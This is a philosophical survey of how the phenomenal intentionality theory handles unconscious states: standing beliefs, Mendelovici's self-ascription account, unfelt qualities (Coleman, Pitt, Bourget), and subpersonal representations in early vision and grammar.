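A direct ascription contains the content it ascribes, as when someone stipulates that her pen stands for the proposition that grass is green. An indirect ascription only refers to the content it ascribes. In Mendelovici's example, someone stipulates that a pen stands for the tallest person within 20 kilometres. The pen then stands for a particular person, even if its owner doesn't know who that is.

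The philosopher's cashing-out thought could be direct or indirect. If it is direct, her thin content stands for a description, namely "the relation such that there can be no difference in X without a difference in Y". If it is indirect, the thin content stands for the relation that fits this description. Similarly, a speaker could use "my first child" to mean the ordinary sense of those words, or to mean Eleni, who is in fact the speaker's first child.

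Direct ascription is a kind of shorthand, and doesn't let people represent anything they couldn't in principle represent already. Indirect ascription lets them represent new things, such as a particular individual or the chemical kind H2O, by ascribing to themselves whatever fits a description or whatever experts mean by a word. It could also explain how Bourget's blind man, Bob, can think about pink, since Bob is presumably disposed to say that by "pink" he means the colour that sighted people call "pink".

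Indirect ascription is therefore one way to explain what Bourget calls deference and matching. It works only if people can already refer to things in the world, and Mendelovici acknowledges that explaining reference is not trivial for a phenomenal intentionality theorist.

### Beliefs as contents of the whole person

The philosopher's thin conscious content serves as a symbol for the full content, but the sleeper has no conscious content that could serve as a symbol. Mendelovici therefore says that people ascribe the contents of standing beliefs to themselves as whole persons, much as we ascribe a moral to a story.

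The fable of the tortoise and the hare means, in part, that persistence beats talent to people who read it that way, though no particular word in it has to mean this and the story isn't a symbol for that proposition. Similarly, a belief is part of what a person takes herself to contain. People have a general sense that their minds contain more than they are conscious of at any moment, and when a suitable content comes to mind, they accept it as something that was already theirs.

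Mendelovici's example is the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Someone who isn't thinking about Paris has this belief if she would accept its content as her own when she considered it. If she would also explain that by "the Eiffel Tower" she means the tall iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built, her standing belief takes on this richer content, although she is thinking of neither content at the moment.

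The sleeper is a similar case. If someone woke him and mentioned monkeys and bananas, he would accept that he believes monkeys like bananas. Because he has this disposition while he sleeps, he already ascribes the belief to himself and so already has it. This is how Mendelovici answers her own worry that beliefs might be like a refrigerator light, which is on only when we look. She thinks beliefs exist even when we aren't looking for them, but that we have only the ones we ascribe to ourselves.

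Mendelovici considers but doesn't adopt the simpler view that a standing belief is a disposition to have a conscious one, because a person can be disposed to have mental states that she doesn't regard as her own. A driver may have a sudden desire to drive off the road without accepting it as one of the things she wants. A man who has just checked his stove may keep thinking anxiously that he left it on without regarding this as what he believes. Self-ascription distinguishes these states from the beliefs and desires a person regards as her own, whereas the capacity to cause conscious thoughts, which Searle appeals to, does not.

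### Attitudes as further contents

The sleeper might have hoped or feared that monkeys like bananas, so something more than that content has to make his state a belief. Mendelovici thinks the attitude is itself further content, whereas most philosophers treat it as separate from content. On her view, believing that monkeys like bananas is representing that it is true, or a fact, that they do, and wanting them to like bananas is representing that it would be good if they did.

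She borrows an argument for this from Pearce. In his example, Sue believes that if she bribes a recruiter, she will get a job. We can understand why she offers the bribe if she also wants the job, but not if she merely also believes that she will get it. A functionalist thinks that wanting something is just being in a state that leads to action in this sort of way, so he can't explain why Sue's state leads to action by calling it a desire. But if wanting the job is representing it as good, Sue can conclude that offering the bribe is good too.

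The argument has some force, but people can judge that a job would be good without wanting it. Mendelovici mentions Pearce's suggestion that desires represent things as rewarding. This may not solve the problem, since it seems possible to judge that something would be rewarding and still not want it. Pearce answers that only desires can represent things in this special way.

Another difficulty is what happens when someone represents a content with nothing added. If she merely entertained it, adding "is true" would only give her a longer content to entertain. Mendelovici therefore suggests that, by default, people accept whatever they represent, and that entertaining a content means representing it as possibly not true.

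The sleeper's attitude, like the rest of the content, is a product of self-ascription. He believes that monkeys like bananas, rather than merely hoping it, because he would accept it as a fact. On Bourget's view, by contrast, his state is a belief partly because of how it relates to his other mental states.

### Why beliefs can be indeterminate

The condition doesn't specify how much reflection is "sufficient." A man might say on one occasion that by "bachelor" he means an unmarried man, and on another that he means a man who is available for marriage. The Pope is a bachelor in the first sense but not in the second. Mendelovici thinks there may be no fact about which sense the man has in mind when he thinks that John is a bachelor.

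The sleeper's belief may be indeterminate in the same way. He might count chimpanzees as monkeys if asked casually, but remember after a moment's thought that they are apes. So it could be indeterminate whether his belief about monkeys covers chimpanzees. It can also be indeterminate whether someone believes that something will happen, or only anticipates or fears it.

Vitasovic objected to indeterminacy of this sort in Kriegel's account, because determinate content is a large part of what phenomenal intentionality is supposed to explain. Mendelovici replies that we have strong evidence of determinacy only for the contents we are immediately aware of. The contents of standing beliefs are just what people take themselves to think beyond that, and she doesn't use them to explain anything that would require them to be determinate. The reply is reasonable, and Kriegel could give much the same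 one.

### Three things that resemble beliefs

Mendelovici's account seems to leave out beliefs that people show in their behaviour but would not accept. She responds by distinguishing beliefs from three other things that someone might reasonably call beliefs, none of which has to represent anything.

- A trait-belief is a set of dispositions to act, think and feel as if something were true. It is a trait in the sense that rudeness is, and someone can be rude without representing anything in particular.
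- An internal-state-belief is a physical or functional state that plays the part in mental processing that philosophers such as Fodor assign to beliefs.
- A folk-psychological-belief is one that a person has just because we can interpret her as having it, for example in order to predict what she will do.

Mendelovici applies these distinctions mainly to implicit bias. Suppose someone sincerely says all groups are equal, but tends to overlook applicants from one group and to judge them less worthy than similar applicants from others. Mendelovici thinks this person may have a trait-belief that members of the group are inferior without believing it. We can usefully describe the person as acting as if she accepted that proposition, but she doesn't represent it. Schwitzgebel would say she is in between believing and not believing. Mendelovici also allows for in-between beliefs, but she thinks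 dispositions like this person's can exist without representing anything.

The same applies to Peacocke's woman, who has a trait-belief that foreign degrees are worse. Strawson had to explain what makes it true that she believes this and not something slightly different, such as that foreign applicants are a risk. Mendelovici doesn't have to, because for her the question is only which description of the woman's behaviour is more useful, and there may be no best answer.

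She also does not think the distinction excuses anyone. People are responsible for their actions, their conscious thoughts and the patterns in them, and their beliefs. If they know, or are in a position to know, that they may be biased, they ought to try to improve.

Tom, who has left his office keys at the gym, is harder to classify. His walk to the office shows that he has a trait-belief that the keys are in his pocket. If someone asked, he would probably remember the cupholder and deny that they are in his pocket, in which case he doesn't believe it. But if he were distracted, he might say that he had his keys and realise a second later that he didn't. Since Mendelovici doesn't say how much reflection is enough, it may be indeterminate what Tom believes, even though it is clear what he is doing.

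Tom's case also shows how little self-ascribed beliefs do to cause behavior. If a trait-belief or an internal state can make Tom cross the campus, presumably it can also do so on days when he has his keys. His belief is then mostly a matter of how he understands himself. Mendelovici accepts something like this. She says that the psychological reality of beliefs is "fairly shallow", and that they matter because people use them to assess themselves and one another as thinkers. Smithies also connects belief with rational assessment, but he doesn't make a person's beliefs depend on what she would accept about herself.

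### Whether self-ascription is too easy

If ascribing a belief to oneself is enough for having it, then someone who has reflected sufficiently can't be wrong about what she believes. Woodward finds this implausible. To get a joke, a listener often needs to know a lot about the people it mentions, and she laughs before she can bring any of this to mind. Woodward infers that her beliefs already have their contents and affect her response, whether or not she is disposed to ascribe them to herself. He also describes recognising a friend, Susanna, and smiling and waving at her. If his mind has opened its "file" on Susanna, but he would say that he had recognised another friend, Krista, he would be mistaken.

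On Mendelovici's view, ascription is supposed to be easy. Once someone has accepted that her pen stands for a certain person, nothing more is needed, and it would be odd to ask whether she might be wrong. Given the later paper, Mendelovici can say that internal-state-beliefs explain the cases of jokes and faces. Woodward would be wrong about which file had opened, but this would be a mistake about her inner processing, not her beliefs.

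This reply is consistent, though it makes a person's beliefs more like her decisions than we usually suppose. The comparison with a pen also makes a problem easy to miss. A mathematician might not yet believe a certain theorem, but would accept it after an afternoon's work because she would find a proof. Mendelovici could say that an afternoon is more reflection than the condition allows, or that the mathematician would accept the theorem as something she had just learned, not something she already thought. The second answer is better, but it requires the condition to distinguish finding a belief from forming one. The sleeper's belief about gravel is a borderline case, since he would accept it at once but might never have thought of it before.

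### Whether it is too demanding

Pautz raises the opposite objection. He imagines a girl, Lina, who grows up alone on an island and has no language. She has beliefs and desires about the animals and objects around her, and it is fairly definite what would make her beliefs true. Her sensory experiences and her dispositions to act in complex ways seem to be enough for this. She doesn't need to be disposed to think that one content cashes out into another, or that she is in a state with a certain content.

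According to Pautz, Mendelovici briefly answers in the book that animals and children might have cashing-out thoughts because such thoughts are undemanding. Pautz wonders whether there is any evidence that they do. The simpler wording in the later paper may help, since Lina might accept that there are fish in the lagoon as her own view without thinking about her states. If people accept by default whatever they represent, she might do this just by having the thought.

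But if having the thought is all it takes to accept it as one's own, the driver's sudden desire would count as hers too. Mendelovici excluded that desire by requiring that the driver regard it as part of what she really wants, and Lina may not be capable of that kind of thought about herself. So the condition can't easily be both strict enough to exclude intrusive thoughts and relaxed enough to include small children. Mendelovici could say that Lina has only trait-beliefs, and that these would explain what she does. That probably wouldn't satisfy Pautz, because he thinks that Lina's beliefs have truth conditions of their own and are not just convenient descriptions of her behaviour.

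### Beliefs that people would disown

Mendelovici accepts that her condition is demanding because it requires people to be able to specify what they believe, if only by referring to it. She argues that this requirement is right, because without it a person could have false or inconsistent beliefs that were completely foreign to her, and could deserve blame for them even though she would reject them if she knew about them. She could also get credit for true beliefs that she in no way endorsed. On Mendelovici's account, people control the part of their minds for which others assess them as thinkers.

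The argument is most convincing about states that people could not recognise as their own, such as an assumption built into the visual system. It is less convincing about Peacocke's woman, because colleagues who notice her hiring decisions may well think she is being unreasonable about foreign degrees, not just that she has a bad habit. Mendelovici can agree that they should criticise the woman, but has to say that they are criticising her actions and patterns of thought, not a belief.

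People also seem to discover beliefs they used to disown. Suppose that after years of denial, the woman looks through her old decisions and concedes that she has always thought foreign degrees were worse. We would naturally say that she has learned something about herself. On Mendelovici's account, it seems that she had only a trait-belief until she became ready to accept the thought as hers, so she is wrong about the past. Mendelovici could say instead that looking through the records counts as sufficient reflection, so the woman had the belief all along. But then she had it while she sincerely denied it, and Mendelovici's argument from control was supposed to show that people don't have such beliefs.

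## Bourget, Pitt and Coleman: experiences we cannot notice

Inflationists, unlike the philosophers discussed so far, think that some of the states we call unconscious might have phenomenal character that the person is unaware of. Such a state would have content that does not derive from conscious thoughts or from an interpreter.

Bourget makes room for experiences we cannot notice by distinguishing two meanings of "unconscious". If it means "non-phenomenal", unconscious states involve no experience by definition. But it can also mean "not introspectible", which applies to states that a person can't observe by attending to her own mind. This definition doesn't rule out experience. Bourget doubts that mice can introspect, for example, but thinks they have experiences.

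Many people nevertheless assume that they could notice any experience they have. Bourget suspects that a fallacy makes this seem obvious. Introspection is our only way of observing experiences directly, so every experience we have directly observed was introspectible. It doesn't follow that all experiences are, just as a telephone survey in which every respondent has a telephone doesn't show that everyone has one.

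This removes a reason for denying that there are experiences we can't notice, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe in them. Bourget recommends suspending judgment until we have a well-confirmed theory of consciousness. Such a theory might imply that the hidden states of our brains are no more conscious than thermostats, or that each of us has far more experiences than we suspected. Bourget doesn't need unnoticed experiences to explain the sleeper's belief, or the repressed beliefs and desires that Freud described, because he thinks these states get their content from dispositions.

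### Penelope

Inflationists suggest we might have experiences that we don't feel at all. These would be stranger than the pain of a mouse that can't introspect, because the mouse still feels its pain. Pitt considers two ways this could happen. A state might be conscious, but not for the person whose behaviour it explains, or it might have phenomenal character without being conscious for anyone.

Pitt illustrates the former with a story in which surgeons connect the brain of a woman called Penelope to a man's, so that her conscious thoughts sometimes cause him to act, although he isn't aware of them. Then they replace half of his brain with half of hers and keep the connections. He now resembles a split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres seem to be separate centres of consciousness. We attribute both centres to the one patient, and Pitt thinks we have a similar reason to attribute Penelope's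 thoughts to the man, since we would have to mention them to explain what he does. If this is possible, perhaps parts of an ordinary brain also have conscious thoughts that the rest of the brain doesn't share.

The story shows that a thought could be conscious and still hidden from someone it affects. It is less clear that the thought would be his. If Penelope thinks that monkeys like bananas and he sincerely denies it, her thought might move his hand towards the fruit bowl without his believing it. To explain the sleeper's belief in this way, we would also have to suppose that something in his head is consciously thinking about monkeys all night.

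### Qualities that nobody feels

Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, defends the more radical idea that there can be qualities nobody feels. He combines three claims:

1. Everything mental is essentially intentional, as Brentano held.
2. Intentionality is essentially based in phenomenal qualities, as the phenomenal intentionality theory says.
3. Some mental states are unconscious, as Freud held.

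Coleman concludes that the mind consists of qualities that carry content and can be conscious or unconscious. Few of the thinkers he draws on would agree. Brentano thought that all mental states were conscious, most defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory think that all phenomenal qualities are conscious, and Freud thought that unconscious processes were quite unlike conscious feelings.

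Coleman speaks of "mental qualities" because "unconscious phenomenal character" sounds like a contradiction. He asks whether the quality we know from seeing red could exist when nobody is aware of it. He borrows Leopold Stubenberg's comparison of such qualities to the colours on a reel of film, which are there whether or not the projector is on. Coleman also compares them to water. We pick water out as a clear, drinkable liquid, but it is essentially H2O, and muddy water is still water. Similarly, consciousness may be how we pick out mental qualities without being essential to them.

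Rosenthal, in *Qualities and Consciousness*, reports that the most widely accepted view makes consciousness part of these qualities, and that many philosophers think no other view is even conceivable. Coleman finds the arguments for the accepted view surprisingly weak. Strawson says that a quality can no more exist without consciousness than a bend in a branch can exist without the branch. Coleman replies that this assumes that qualities are ways of being conscious, which is the point at issue. John Foster asks how a person's awareness could bring a quality into existence. Coleman answers that the quality already exists and awareness only reveals it.

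Charles Siewert's objection is harder to answer. He says that experiences of yellow and blue differ in how things look to someone, and that no unconscious states could differ in this way. Coleman replies that when something looks yellow to a person, there is both a quality and her awareness of it, and the quality could exist without the awareness. Both descriptions of the experience are consistent, and we can't settle which is right by introspection because we never introspect the quality without being aware of it.

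Pitt argues that being conscious is at least distinct from having a particular phenomenal quality. Being in pain and seeing yellow are conscious in the same sense but feel different, so being conscious can't be the same property as being painful or yellowish. But distinct properties may still be inseparable. Being coloured is distinct from being red, since blue things are coloured in the same sense, yet nothing could be red without being coloured. The idea of an unfelt quality seems coherent, in that nobody has derived a contradiction from it, but this doesn't establish that such qualities are possible.

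Searle gives the example of someone with chronic back pain who falls asleep. On Coleman's view, unlike Searle's, there is a fact about whether the pain continued during sleep, because its quality was either still there or not.

### Three colours that seem to match

Pitt's most intricate argument for unfelt qualities starts from colour samples. Suppose chip A looks exactly the same colour as chip B, and B looks the same as C, but A looks different from C. Then A and B can't be the same colour, because if they were, B would look different from C too. So A and B differ in a way the viewer can't see. This is unsurprising, since there is more to a chip than how it looks.

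Pitt applies the same reasoning to experiences. Suppose someone has three coloured afterimages, E, F and G. E seems to match F, and F seems to match G, but E doesn't seem to match G. If E and F had the same phenomenal colour, F would seem different from G, as E does. Since F seems to match G, E and F have different phenomenal colours. But E and F don't differ in the person's conscious experience, so Pitt infers that at least one of them has a phenomenal colour that isn't conscious. Philosophers call this a phenomenal sorites, after the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Michael Lockwood had already published a similar argument.

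One might object that an afterimage is nothing but an appearance, so it must have whatever colour it appears to have. Pitt replies that F appears to have both E's colour and G's, and since those colours differ, it can't have both.

David Chalmers and Andrew Lee each suggested to Pitt that the difference between E and F might be conscious even though the person can't detect it. Pitt thinks this is contradictory because, on his view, being aware of a conscious experience is simply having it. But someone who accepts Bourget's distinction can say that the person feels the difference but can't introspect it, as a mouse might feel a pain it can't introspect. The three colours would then be evidence for experiences we can't fully notice rather than for qualities that nobody feels.

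The case can also be explained without any hidden colour. Howard Robinson suggested that chip B has no constant appearance, and looks like A when we compare it with A and like C when we compare it with C. Pitt adopts this idea for afterimages and says that F must appear other than it is in at least one of the comparisons. But while a chip stays the same when its look changes, an afterimage may not. Perhaps F becomes a slightly different experience when the person turns from E to G. Pitt himself says that if attending to an experience makes a phenomenal difference, the experience has changed.

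He also concedes that he has no philosophical answer to someone who doubts that such series of experiences ever occur. Only psychologists could find out whether they do, and he regards the argument as suggestive rather than conclusive.

### What could count as evidence

Nobody can introspect an unfelt quality, so any evidence for one has to be indirect. Lockwood and Rosenthal argue from the effects of qualities. For example, felt anger makes people shout, so if an unconscious state makes someone shout in the same way, it is probably anger with the same quality. A sceptic can reply that the unconscious state has the same effect without having the quality.

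Coleman (2024), in *An Argument for Unconscious Mental Qualities*, tries to show that this reply has unacceptable consequences. About a tenth of adults in Western countries have restless legs syndrome. They get a crawling feeling in their legs and an overwhelming urge to move them, and moving relieves the feeling for a while. Doctors include the feeling in the diagnostic criteria, and patients say that they move because of it. But their legs also move during sleep, even when it is presumably dreamless. Researchers assume that the same brain mechanism is at work day and night.

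Suppose the sceptic is right that the mechanism involves no creeping quality at night. Then the mechanism can move a leg without one. Since the same mechanism operates during the day, the feeling plays no causal role then either, and patients are wrong to think that it makes them move. Coleman finds this so implausible that he thinks we should instead say that the quality is part of the mechanism even at night, and that patients feel it only when they are awake.

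The argument depends on how much the daytime and nighttime cases have in common. A cold can make someone cough in her sleep, and when she is awake it can make her clear her throat because it tickles. The same illness produces similar behaviour in two ways, only one of which involves a feeling. Restless legs might be like this. Coleman considers the reply that the causes differ, and objects that it abandons the assumption behind decades of research just to avoid unfelt qualities. But he acknowledges that researchers rarely state this assumption and that theories of the mechanism are still somewhat hypothetical. Researchers could perhaps keep the idea of a common underlying disorder but give up the claim that every movement has exactly the same immediate cause.

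The argument also seems to undermine the importance of feeling. If the unfelt quality is enough to move a leg at night, it should be enough during the day, and being conscious of it would add nothing. Coleman discusses this worry, and suggests elsewhere in the paper that consciousness may allow a kind of executive control. But if that control helps cause the daytime movements, their cause isn't quite the same as at night, which is what his opponents claim.

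People with aphantasia report having no mental images. According to Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025), in *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, they often do about as well as others on tasks that seem to require imagery. A surprising number also show priming effects that psychologists associate with imagery, and studies that decode brain activity have found information related to imagery in their visual cortex. *Mental imagery and unconscious mental qualities* (2025) argues that unconscious images contribute to these tasks by having the same kind of qualities as conscious ones. The findings suggest that something in these people's brains functions like an image. Whether it also has an image's qualities is the same question that the sleeping leg raised, and better decoding wouldn't obviously answer it.

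Some of the states in question might turn out to be conscious. Ian Phillips holds that we should assume by default that perception is always conscious. In *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, Berger and Mylopoulos defend the evidence for unconscious perception. If Phillips is right, some experiments that seem to reveal unconscious perception may have found experiences that people fail to report. That would help Bourget's version of inflationism but not Coleman's.

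### Whether the sleeper's belief could be an experience

Even if there is an unfelt creeping quality, much more argument is needed to show that there are unfelt beliefs about monkeys. Crane and Pitt have disagreed about whether beliefs can be experiences. Crane argues that beliefs are never conscious. He takes William James's stream of consciousness to consist of events, such as judging that monkeys like bananas. On his view, a belief is a state that can last for years, so it can't be part of the stream, though it can give rise to judgments that are.

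Pitt worries that this commits Crane to unconscious phenomenal character, which both of them reject. If all content consists of phenomenal character and beliefs have content, then beliefs that are never conscious must have phenomenal character that is never conscious. Pitt also asks how we acquire beliefs on Crane's view. When someone sees that it is raining, she seems to form a conscious belief, which she then stores. Pitt concludes that beliefs are essentially conscious, so what remains when the person stops thinking isn't strictly a belief.

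Coleman's *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief* (2021) rejects both positions. Against Crane, Coleman argues that the stream of consciousness could include states. A pain may last an hour and still seem wholly present at every moment, so a belief might be conscious in the same way. Against Pitt, Coleman argues that we need unconscious beliefs to explain what people do. A pedestrian's belief about which way the traffic is flowing can guide her steps without coming to mind. Because the belief is affecting her behavior now, Coleman thinks it must be an occurrent state, not just a disposition to have a conscious thought. Anyone who accepts both this and the phenomenal intentionality theory should conclude that the belief has unfelt qualities.

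Coleman rejects the derivativist alternative for much the same reason as Strawson does. He says that crediting a disposition with the content of the thought it would produce is like saying that a bomb is in some sense exploding because it would explode if someone lit the fuse. Derivativists can give him the same reply they can give Strawson.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that nobody seems to extend inflationism to standing beliefs, but Coleman's work suggests that this needs qualifying. He claims that some of the beliefs we aren't thinking about are occurrent and have qualities, and many philosophers would classify those beliefs as standing. He doesn't claim that mere dispositions have qualities. He compares believing to a company's endorsement of a sports team, which is fully in force at every moment for years. If the sleeper's belief that monkeys like bananas is like that,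 the sleeper endorses that thought all night without feeling anything.

Coleman doesn't treat everything we would readily agree to as a belief. He says he didn't believe that Barack Obama has two lungs until he considered the matter, although he could have worked it out from his other beliefs. Likewise, the sleeper is probably only disposed to believe that monkeys don't like gravel. So Coleman, unlike Bourget and Pautz, doesn't need to explain how this supposed belief gets its content before anyone has had the thought.

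Coleman's account suits the case of Tom's forgotten keys. Tom's belief that they are in his pocket is guiding him across the campus, and on Coleman's view it can have its own content whatever Tom would say if asked. The sleeper, however, isn't doing anything that his belief about monkeys would explain. Coleman posits unconscious beliefs mainly because they fill gaps in our explanations of thought and action, so we have much less reason to think that the sleeper's belief is active. A stored trace that helps to produce the thought tomorrow would explain it just as well.

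Inflationism would also change the phenomenal intentionality theory. Pitt notes that if there are unfelt qualities, the link between consciousness and intentionality is only indirect, since content comes from the qualities whether or not anyone is conscious of them. But the case for the theory began with felt experiences. We judge that a reddish experience must represent redness by considering what it is like to have one, and it isn't clear that we can judge the same of a reddish quality that isn't like anything for anyone. Coleman therefore needs a separate reason to think that unfelt qualities have content, but in his argument from Brentano, Freud and the phenomenal intentionality theory, he assumes that the theory's claim about felt qualities also applies to unfelt ones.

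## Early vision and grammar: processing that never becomes conscious

Coleman's pedestrian could say which way the traffic was flowing if someone asked her, but she couldn't report most of the subpersonal states that cognitive scientists call representations, however carefully she attended to her own mind. Whether these states refute the phenomenal intentionality theory, as some philosophers think, depends on what scientists mean by "representation".

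### Edges, slots and clicks

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing the cats light and dark spots. The spots had little effect, but one cell fired rapidly when they slid a glass slide into their equipment. They worked out that it was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge moving across the cat's retina. The cell responded only to edges at a particular slant, and other cells responded to other slants. Vision scientists say that such cells represent edges, or help to. Because the cats were anaesthetised, they presumably had no experience of an edge.

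A different kind of evidence comes from D.F., a woman whom Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described in 1991. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged her brain. She could see colours and textures but couldn't recognise shapes or say which way an object slanted. The experimenters put a slot in front of her and varied its angle. She did very badly when they asked her to hold a card at the same angle, but she could post the card through the slot almost as well as people without brain damage, and she began turning the card while her hand was still on its way.

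Goodale and Milner argue that the dorsal stream, a pathway from the visual cortex towards the top of the brain, represents the slot's angle and guides the hand, while damage to another pathway prevents D.F. from consciously seeing the angle. Researchers still disagree about how separate the two pathways' functions are. Blindsight is similar. People with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field but often guess correctly what is there. Block (1995) classes the stimuli there as unconscious in both senses he distinguishes, meaning that the person doesn't experience them and can't freely use information about them in reasoning and speech.

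A 1966 experiment by Merrill Garrett, Thomas Bever and Jerry Fodor shows why psychologists posit hidden grammatical structure. They recorded pairs of sentences such as "Your hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical" and "In her hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical", and spliced the tape so that the shared words came from the same recording. Listeners heard a sentence in one ear and a click in the other, then reported where in the sentence the click came. They tended to move it towards the main grammatical break, which comes after "Anna" in the first sentence and after "marrying" in the second. The shared words sounded the same in both, so their sound couldn't explain the difference. Some psychologists later suspected that listeners were guessing where the click belonged, not mishearing it, but even so, the guesses followed a structure that the listeners hadn't consciously worked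 out.

### What the word does in the explanations

In all three cases, scientists start from the fact that something in the brain varies with a feature of the world or of a sentence. To count as a representation, the inner state also has to play a role in some further process, since a sunburn varies with exposure to the sun and no scientist says that it represents the sun. For example, something in D.F.'s brain varies with the angle of the slot, and that variation causes her hand to turn as it does.

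Scientists also allow that a representation can be mistaken. Some cells in the visual cortex of monkeys fire when a pattern suggests an edge where there is no change in brightness. If "represents an edge" meant only "fires because of an edge", this wouldn't count as an error. It does count as one because these cells normally help the animal find the boundaries of objects.

Some philosophers think these explanations need even less. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, holds that a theory of edge detection has to specify the mathematical function that the cells compute, which maps light intensities to a measure of how sharply they change. Similarly, a theory of reaching may describe the brain as subtracting one vector from another to get from the hand's position to the target's. For Egan, saying that the results represent edges or distances is a gloss that connects the mathematics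 to the question of how animals see and reach. If the same cells were in an environment where their firing correlated with shadows instead, they would compute the same function, but we would choose a different gloss.

Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, agrees that psychologists don't always need to appeal to content. He thinks they need it to classify states without mentioning how those states relate to one another or to things outside the mind. But they don't need it for highly encapsulated processes, which draw on little information from the rest of the mind. Early vision is the usual example. On this view, psychologists need content for states like the sleeper's belief, which could bear on almost anything he thinks about, but not for the cells.

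Fodor disagreed, and Egan quotes his remark that cognitive science "is mostly about intentional states as such". Some of the people who did the experiments meant something stronger by "representation", so we can't simply say that scientists use the word in a modest sense.

### How the states differ from beliefs

In the 1970s, Stephen Stich called states like these "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. He pointed out that besides being inaccessible to consciousness, they have little effect on the rest of a person's thinking. Suppose a speaker's brain uses a certain rule of grammar, and she comes to believe that if this rule is correct, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken about language. The stored rule helps her understand sentences, but it won't lead her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If she consciously believed the rule, she would draw that conclusion at once.

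The sleeper's belief is different. If he learned that any animal that likes bananas needs a certain vitamin, he would be ready to conclude that monkeys need it. This is a reason to treat the two kinds of state separately, as Mendelovici does. In her view, subpersonal states, unlike the beliefs that people ascribe to themselves, represent only in a "deflationary" sense. Citing a proposition can help describe them because they track things or play a part in inferences that involve genuine representations. We similarly use numbers to describe temperatures, although temperatures do not represent numbers.

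### Whether the theory conflicts with the science

Searle believed that his connection principle excludes most of the unconscious states that cognitive scientists posit. When someone turns her head while looking at a fixed object, her eyes turn the other way at the same speed. A reflex that starts from the balance organs of the inner ear produces this movement, and Searle thought that saying she unconsciously follows a rule merely describes what the reflex achieves. He expected the same to be true of the rules that linguists and vision scientists propose.

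Eye reflexes are a favourable example for Searle because one short circuit produces nearly all of the response. But listeners in the click experiment could divide the same string of sounds differently depending on the preceding words, even in sentences they had never heard. An explanation that mentioned only neurons would leave out what all these cases have in common. Searle could accept that the grammatical description is useful and deny only that the brain state is literally about clauses, but then it's hard to see which of the scientists' results he would be rejecting.

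Graham, Horgan and Tienson (2007) saw no conflict between the theory and this research, and neither does Mendelovici. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their position, everybody agrees that the unconscious states in question track things, play functional roles and have no phenomenal character, and that it can be fruitful to treat them as if they had content. The two sides disagree only about whether the states really are intentional, and no experiment on vision or grammar seems to depend on the answer.

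This seems right about the experiments, though not about every interpretation scientists and philosophers have given of them. Anyone who denies that the cells are intentional contradicts Fodor's description of what cognitive science is about. But that description is a philosophical claim, and Egan's work suggests that the explanations would still work without it.

### Bourget's mouse

Bourget holds that every intentional state other than an experience is derived, and he offers three replies to those who cite early vision, the dorsal stream or grammar as counterexamples. One is that these states aren't obviously intentional. We don't yet have a well-established theory of intentionality, so we have to judge doubtful cases by comparing them with clear ones, which are experiences and attitudes such as belief. States that merely carry information may resemble these too little to count as intentional.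 They could be representations that help to cause mental states without being mental themselves.

But if they are intentional, Bourget thinks, then they are derived. He imagines removing the early visual system of a mouse, including its eyes, and keeping it working outside the animal. We probably wouldn't say that the isolated system had intentional states. Bourget thinks it would seem further from having them than a digital camera does. He infers that information-carrying states deserve to be called intentional, at best, only when they belong to a larger perceptual and cognitive system, and so only because of their relations to other intentional states. (His remaining reply is that they might be experiences that the subject can't notice.)

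The verdict on the mouse is plausible, but the inference goes too far. A steering wheel steers only as part of a car, but this isn't because other parts of the car steer. Likewise, perhaps the cells represent edges only when the rest of the mouse uses their activity to get around, whether or not anything else in the mouse represents anything. Someone who explains representation by its role in guiding behaviour would therefore expect Bourget's result.

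Defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory also have a reason not to rely much on cases where a part is removed from the body, since they think a brain in a vat would keep its mental life. Bourget could fairly answer that a whole brain includes the larger system that the mouse's early visual system has lost. But then what matters is what the system includes, and we still need an argument that it must include experience.

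### Real content for the cells

Kriegel's account goes further than Bourget's in ascribing content to unconscious states. His ideal interpreter would ascribe content both to the state that guides D.F.'s hand and to the cells that register the offset between the two retinal images. No other derivativist account accommodates cognitive science as fully. But the experimenters don't seem to need Kriegel's account. They discovered what the state tracks and what it does, and they would probably be surprised to learn that its content also depends on the conscious thoughts of a possible being.

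Martin Davies proposed a different compromise in *Consciousness and the varieties of aboutness* (1994). According to the encyclopedia, he argued that Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality, but that cognitive scientists invoke other kinds that don't depend on consciousness. A belief about edges and a cell that responds to them could then both be about edges, in different ways. Someone who accepted this could grant all of Searle's argument about aspectual shape without asking vision scientists to change how they work.

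Davies and Mendelovici seem to disagree mainly about whether the word "intentionality" applies to the cells. Both think that the property scientists attribute to the cells is real, that it doesn't depend on consciousness and that it may differ from the aboutness of conscious thought. Davies counts it as a kind of aboutness, which makes the moderate thesis false, because some intentional states then neither are experiences nor get their content from them. Mendelovici counts it as representation in a deflationary sense, so the cells don't threaten the thesis. If extending the word "intentionality" to a further property can make a thesis about all intentionality false, its defenders should say which property they mean before they generalise about it.

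### Where Horgan and his co-authors stand

Philosophers report the views of Horgan, Tienson and Graham in different ways. The encyclopedia groups their 2007 chapter with eliminativism about unconscious states, but says Horgan and Tienson are not eliminativists about standing states. Bourget lists the same chapter among works sympathetic to the idea that every other intentional state derives from experience, a view that sounds like derivativism. In *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, Bailey and Richards (2013) attribute to all three only the claim that phenomenology alone determines some intentional content.

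Most of the difference disappears if we separate what Horgan and Tienson argue for from what they believe. Horgan and Tienson (2002) mainly argue that phenomenology alone determines "a kind of intentionality" that is common in human mental life. Bailey and Richards criticise this claim, which leaves open whether unconscious states have content of another kind. But Horgan and Tienson also say in a note that the right view is at least very close to that of Laird Addis, who held that only states of consciousness are literally intentional. Addis counted beliefs that a person isn't thinking about as mental because of their relation to states of consciousness, but a cell that detects edges has no obvious place on his list of mental things.

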